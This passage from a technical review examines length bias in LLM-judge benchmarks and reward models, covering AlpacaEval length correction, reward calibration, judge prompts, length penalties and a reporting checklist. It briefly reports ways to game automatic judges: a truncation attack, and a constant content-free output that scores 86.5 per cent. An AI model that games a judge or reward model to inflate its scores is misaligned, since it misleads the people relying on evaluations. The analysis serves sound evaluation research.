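Dubois and colleagues report that gameability fell from about 25 to 10 per cent, but the improvement was very uneven. GPT-4 Turbo's scores now span 10 points instead of 41, and Mixtral's hardly vary, but Claude's still span 12 points, down from 15. Claude's relative spread fell by almost half, largely because the correction raised its average score, and gameability is calculated by dividing the spread by that average. On the log-odds scale (the x in the regression), which doesn't have this problem, the gap between Claude's concise and detailed scores shrank by about 40 per cent.

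The prompt can therefore still change how the models rank. Claude trails the June 2023 GPT-4 by 5 points when both use the standard prompt, but draws level when only Claude uses the detailed prompt. Some of the remaining change in score may reflect better answers.

The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena also rose, from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. A bootstrap test, which repeats the calculation on random resamples of the data, gave a p-value of 0.07 for the difference, so the evidence for an improvement is only suggestive. The correlation also depends on which models are compared. LMSYS (2024) found a correlation of 0.91 between the corrected scores and Arena's ranking for 20 top models, which were closer in ability. LMSYS was comparing AlpacaEval with its own benchmark, Arena-Hard, which reached 0.94.

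Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, repeated the comparison with three versions of Arena's ranking.

| Arena ranking | Correlation, raw | Correlation, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 0.927 | 0.975 |
| August 2024 | 0.944 | 0.953 |
| August 2024, adjusted for length | 0.917 | 0.969 |

With more models in the August ranking, most of the improvement disappeared, but it returned when the researchers used the length-adjusted version of that ranking. One would expect this if Arena's voters also favour longer answers, because correcting only the judge removes a preference it shares with the voters. A higher correlation with uncorrected votes is therefore a poor test of a length correction.

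The corrected score also depends heavily on the judge. Mistral Large's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 28.2 per cent when Claude 3 Opus was the judge and 45.5 per cent when Mistral Large judged itself. However, all three judges that Dubois and colleagues tried ranked five models in the same order.

### Does the correction remove useful information?

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* uses the human votes described earlier to argue that the length-controlled win rate overcorrects for length. The table compares three ways of prompting GPT-4. In the first column of votes, people compared GPT-4's answers with the ordinary AlpacaEval baseline, and in the last, with answers of similar length.

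| Prompt | Human votes, ordinary baseline (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Human votes, similar length (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.81 | 35.16 | 29.56 |
| Detailed | 61.61 | 54.13 | 56.02 |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.70 | 49.37 | 58.88 |

The corrected score differs from the first set of votes by an average of 16 points, which the paper calls a significant misalignment. But those votes compared answers of very different lengths, while the correction estimates the result at equal lengths. The votes on answers of similar length are a fairer standard, and the corrected score differs from them by an average of under 6 points. That standard is still imperfect, because the concise answers were compared with short references, whereas the regression estimates how longer versions of them would do against the ordinary baseline.

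The third prompt remains a problem for the correction. Its corrected score is just below 50, which implies that the prompt didn't improve GPT-4's answers at all, but people preferred the answers it produced 59 per cent of the time at similar length. This fits the concern that φ includes some of the value of the content. For a task where readers want coverage, an evaluator should use the corrected score as a supplement to the raw one.

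### When one system is always longer

The regression can separate strength from length only if a system's answers are sometimes longer than the baseline's and sometimes not. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) calls this the positivity assumption and points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check it. One of the paper's models wrote answers averaging 1,883 characters longer than those of the model it started from, so its corrected score may be inaccurate.

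Suppose every answer from the invented system is exactly one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and the system wins 59 per cent of the time. A strength of −0.4 with a length coefficient of 1 fits these results perfectly, and so does a strength of 0.36 with a length coefficient of 0. The corrected win rate is 40 per cent in the first case and 59 per cent in the second, and collecting more verdicts at that length cannot settle which is right.

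Dubois and colleagues use regularisation, which penalises large values of φ. With data like these, the penalty favours the smaller coefficient, so a system that is always wordy would probably keep much of its advantage. An evaluator can check for the problem by counting how often each system's answer is shorter than the baseline's. If this almost never happens, *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* suggests prompting the system for shorter or longer answers to get the missing data.

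### Scores that reward short answers

A correction can also be too generous to short answers. Dubois and colleagues tested this by cutting most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, keeping intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7 per cent, but the corrected win rate without regularisation was 25.9 per cent.

In these data, nearly every short answer loses and nearly every answer of normal length wins. The regression therefore gives length a very large coefficient and predicts that the system would do well if all its answers were as long as the baseline's. The penalty on φ limits the size of that coefficient, so the fit attributes more of the losses to the system's weakness. With the penalty, the corrected score fell to 12.2 per cent. Dubois and colleagues found that the penalty had almost no effect on systems not designed to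 game the metric.

The attack wouldn't have helped GPT-4. The versions of GPT-4 on the leaderboard had corrected scores of at least 30.2 per cent with their answers intact, more than the attack achieved even without regularisation. Ordinary brevity didn't help either, since the concise prompt lowered the corrected score of all six models in the test above. But the result shows that whether the correction works depends on why an answer is short, which the regression cannot account for.

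A developer can still gain several points on a length-corrected score by tuning length within a normal range. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) trained a version of Llama-3-8B to follow length limits, and its length-controlled win rate ranged from 23 to 29 per cent as the limit varied.

Correcting for length also does not fix a judge's other weaknesses. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) report in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* that a content-free output, the same for every prompt, scored 76.9 per cent before correction and 86.5 per cent after.

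### Normalised and balanced win rates

Dubois and colleagues compared their method with two simpler ones that AlpacaEval's users had proposed. The length-normalised win rate divides the raw win rate by a function of the average difference in length. The length-balanced win rate averages two win rates, one for instructions on which the system wrote more than the baseline and one for those on which it wrote less. The last column of the table shows how many percentage points the truncation attack gained over its raw score.

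| Score | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Gameability | Gain from truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Length-normalised | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

The balanced score is easy to explain but fragile. Suppose a system writes more than the baseline on 795 of the 805 instructions and wins 60 per cent of those, and wins 3 of the other 10. Its balanced score is 45 per cent, but those 10 answers count for half of the weighting, so one more win among them would raise the score by 5 points. Truncation exploits the same weakness, because a system that loses wherever it writes less than the baseline and wins almost everywhere else gets a balanced score close to 50 per cent, even if it has only a handful of good answers.

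The normalised score did surprisingly well and was harder to exploit through truncation than the length-controlled one. It needs only the raw win rate and the average lengths, so it suits an evaluator who doesn't have the individual verdicts. However, it no longer behaves like a win rate, and the choice of length function is arbitrary. The regression is the better choice for an evaluator who has the individual verdicts and a good mix of longer and shorter answers.

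### References of similar length

AdapAlpaca, the length-matched test described earlier, avoids the need for a statistical correction by matching the length of the reference to that of the answer. It compares a 150-word answer with a short reference and a 700-word answer with a long one.

For the three prompts in the earlier table, the judge's win rates on AdapAlpaca were 28.44, 55.36 and 57.81 per cent, which differ from the human votes at similar length by about 1 point on average. On the original AlpacaEval, the raw difference between the judge and people was about 4 points. The judge and people agreed better when length varied less, but the comparison covers only three prompts for one model and 25 raters.

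*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* concludes that preventing the bias is more reliable than correcting it afterwards. Matching lets the judge compare real answers at the relevant length, so nobody has to extrapolate. But, as the paper acknowledges, it assumes that GPT-4 can write equally good references at every length. A question that needs 20 words has no good 900-word answer, so a system that writes 900 words will be compared with a reference that GPT-4 also had to pad, and it may win half the time. Matching therefore removes the reward for padding but doesn't penalize it.

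The method suits comparisons between two versions of one model, such as before and after preference training. When systems' usual lengths differ greatly, the evaluator should also report whether each system's responses were a sensible length, because matching hides this.

### Calibrating reward models

Huang and colleagues correct the scores of a reward model, for which there may be no baseline or win rate. They assume that each reward is the sum of a part that reflects quality and a bias that depends only on length. They estimate the bias from the average reward of answers of about the same length and subtract it. Their preferred version uses locally weighted regression, which fits a line to the rewards of answers of similar length and gives the closest in length the most weight.

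Suppose a reward model gives 3.0 to a 200-word answer and 3.4 to a 400-word answer to the same question. Across the collection, answers of about 200 words average 2.5 and answers of about 400 words average 3.1. The longer answer scores 0.4 higher, but the averages for the two lengths differ by 0.6. Calibration subtracts that 0.6, which leaves the longer answer 0.2 below the shorter one.

The method needs no training, and calibrating 300,000 answers took 30 seconds on one processor. Huang and colleagues tested it with 33 reward models on RewardBench, where the score is the percentage of pairs in which a model gives the better answer the higher reward. Locally weighted regression raised the average score by 3.11 points. The usual alternative, which deducts 0.001 from the reward for every character, raised it by 2.18 points. With the regression, the most improved model gained 9.22 points and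 the worst affected lost about 1 point.

Calibration's advantage over a fixed deduction was clearer when eight of the reward models ranked AlpacaEval's systems. Their average gameability, calculated from the published figures, was 30 per cent without correction, 21 with the fixed deduction, 13 with the length-controlled regression and 10 with calibration. Reward models use different scales, so one deduction can be too small for some and too large for others. For the reward model Eurus, the deduction left gameability unchanged at 37.8 per cent, while calibration reduced it to 11.8. Calibration can also correct a preference for short answers, which some newer reward models seem to have and which a deduction would make worse.

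The main weakness of this correction is that it assumes length is unrelated to quality, so it counts any real advantage of longer answers as bias. Huang and colleagues partly address this with a constant that sets how much of the estimated bias to subtract. In the example, subtracting half of it would cut the longer answer's lead to 0.1. Choosing the constant means deciding how much length should count, and the evaluator should base that decision on human ratings or checkable answers.

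Pooling answers to different questions can cause another error. For example, the AllenAI model's rewards rose with length in a pooled test but not among answers to the same open question. Subtracting the pooled trend from the scores would penalise longer answers for no reason. Subtracting each question's average reward first, and measuring each answer's length relative to the other answers to that question, should reduce this error.

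Calibrated rewards can also improve training. Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on preference pairs chosen with either original or calibrated rewards. For one reward model, calibration raised the trained model's length-controlled win rate from 41.8 to 51.4 per cent and cut its average answer length from 2,404 to 1,867 characters. The length-controlled win rate favours shorter answers by design, so the average score on eight other benchmarks is better evidence. Calibration raised that score only modestly, from 60.5 to 61.9, and both scores were below the model's 62.7 before this training.

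An LLM judge that marks answers one at a time needs a similar correction. In *From Sub-Ability Diagnosis to Human-Aligned Generation*, Yuan, Tan and colleagues (2025) fit a linear regression of the judge's mark on the writing method, the model and the text's length, then set the length coefficient to zero. If the coefficient is 0.2 marks per hundred words, a 400-word text with a mark of 4.2 drops to 3.4, while a 250-word text with a mark of 4.0 drops to 3.5 and now ranks higher. A linear regression gives the thousandth word the same effect as the hundredth, so this correction works best when the texts are roughly similar in length.

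### Changing the judge's prompt

Correcting the judge would be simpler than adjusting its scores. Soumik tested several ways to do this, including a rubric, step-by-step reasoning and asking for a verdict in both orders. The strongest overall was a combination in which the judge scored five criteria and reasoned step by step, once in each order, with a tie recorded if the two verdicts disagreed. The table compares this combination with a simple prompt. Agreement is measured against human preferences on 400 pairs from MT-Bench, and length bias is the score b on the 50 expansion pairs described earlier.

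| Judge | Agreement with people (%) | Length bias |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 → 69.5 | −0.12 → +0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 → 71.0 | +0.24 → +0.36 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0 → 69.5 | +0.44 → +0.56 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 → 65.7 | −0.04 → +0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 → 65.5 | +0.40 → +0.32 |

Agreement rose by up to 11.5 points, but four of the five judges favoured longer text more than before. With 50 pairs, most of these changes could be due to chance, though GPT-4o's change is large. The criteria may have contributed, since two of them were completeness and depth of reasoning, and a longer text can easily seem better on both. Soumik concludes that no strategy reduced length bias consistently and calls this an open problem.

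A judge's agreement with people can rise because people also prefer longer text, or because the judge handles ties better, so better agreement is not evidence of less length bias. Llama's share of ties rose from 4 to 20 per cent with the combined method, close to people's 24 per cent, which probably accounts for some of its improved agreement.

Having the judge compare each pair of answers in both orders can lower accuracy. On LLMBar, a set of pairs in which one answer is clearly better but the other looks attractive, it cut GPT-4o's agreement with the correct labels from 73.4 to 62.3 per cent, because contradictory verdicts became ties, which counted as wrong. Using both orders to remove position bias also doesn't reduce length bias, so evaluators still need a separate correction for length.

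A prompt can also mention length explicitly. *GOPO* (2026) has its judge choose a winner on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and the answer that wins most criteria wins overall. For verbosity, the judge considers whether an answer is too brief, too long or about right for the question. This definition is sensible, but it affects only one of the five votes. If extra length makes an answer seem more helpful, correct and sophisticated, the answer can win those three votes and therefore the comparison.

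### Penalties, ties and word limits in current benchmarks

Some recent benchmarks deduct points for length. HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark, deducts 1.47 points on a 100-point scale for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, so a 4,000-character answer loses about 5.9 points. Beyond the threshold, another 500 characters are worth including only if they add more than 1.47 points before the deduction. This gives developers a clear rule and makes the length policy public.

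It is difficult to decide how large a length deduction should be. In the medical benchmark of Zhao and colleagues, longer answers gained about 5.8 points per 1,000 characters. The deduction of 2.9 points per 1,000 characters would cancel only half of that gain, so longer answers would still score higher. Zhao and colleagues use an adjustment modelled on HealthBench Professional's that also gives credit for shorter answers. This credit needs particular care in medicine, because an answer can earn it by leaving out a warning. The rubric should therefore deduct more for missing a required point than an answer could gain by omitting it.

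A benchmark that compares pairs can instead declare a tie when the longer answer wins only narrowly. This removes the small wins that length is most likely to have caused. The judge must score how much better one answer is, and a judge with a strong length bias may give a clear win where there should be a tie. If the threshold for "longer" is fixed, developers also have an incentive to keep answers just below it.

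Arena-Hard-v2 includes a length term in the Bradley-Terry model that combines its verdicts. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* reports standard and length-controlled scores from the same answers and verdicts. On hard prompts, a model trained with the paper's method for controlling length had a length-controlled score of 17.3, and one trained for quality alone had 16.6. The uncertainty intervals extend more than a point in each direction and overlap, so the result supports the claim that shorter answers lose little quality, but not that they are better.

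An evaluator designing a new test can put a length limit in the instruction. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* argues that the right length is undefined for many questions and that stating a limit removes the ambiguity. All the systems then have the same task, and the judge no longer has to guess how much detail the reader wanted. But a limit chosen to suit one system would bring the bias back.

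Systems don't always obey length limits. Yuan and colleagues cite a finding that GPT-4 Turbo broke them almost half the time. In their own tests, five open models using a standard method of planning and then writing missed exact targets by 18 per cent on average, even when only the best of several attempts was counted. Using an external word counter and rewriting reduced the error to under 6 per cent. An upper limit with a small tolerance is therefore more practical than an exact target. *LARFT* (2026) uses benchmarks that score adherence to the requested length, and one of them also scores quality separately. Separate scores are easier to interpret than a single score in which good writing can make up for ignoring the limit.

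No single setting is likely to suit every task. Chen and colleagues found that judges became less accurate as texts got longer in some collections of long texts but not in others, and their preference for length may also vary between collections. Evaluators should refit a regression, or choose a new deduction, for each test set and each judge.

### A checklist for reporting a comparison

1. Publish the length policy, the judge's exact version and its prompt, and say whether the policy existed before anyone saw the scores.
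2. Give the average and median length of each system's answers, the share that reached the token limit, and the share that were shorter than the baseline's. If a system was almost never shorter, mark its corrected score as unreliable.
3. Report the judge's results on expansion and truncation pairs, with each pair in both orders.
4. Show how well a length-only baseline reproduces the ranking.
5. Put the raw and corrected scores side by side, calculated from the same answers and verdicts. To get an interval for the corrected score, resample the instructions and refit the regression each time.
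6. Run each leading system again with a request for brevity and a request for detail, and publish all three scores before and after correction.
7. Add a measure of quality that doesn't depend on preferences, such as passed tests.
8. Read a sample of each system's winning answers, including the shortest and the longest, and publish the full set.
9. If the raw and corrected scores put two systems in different orders, name a winner only if the measure in step 7 supports it. Otherwise, report that the order depends on how much credit length deserves.
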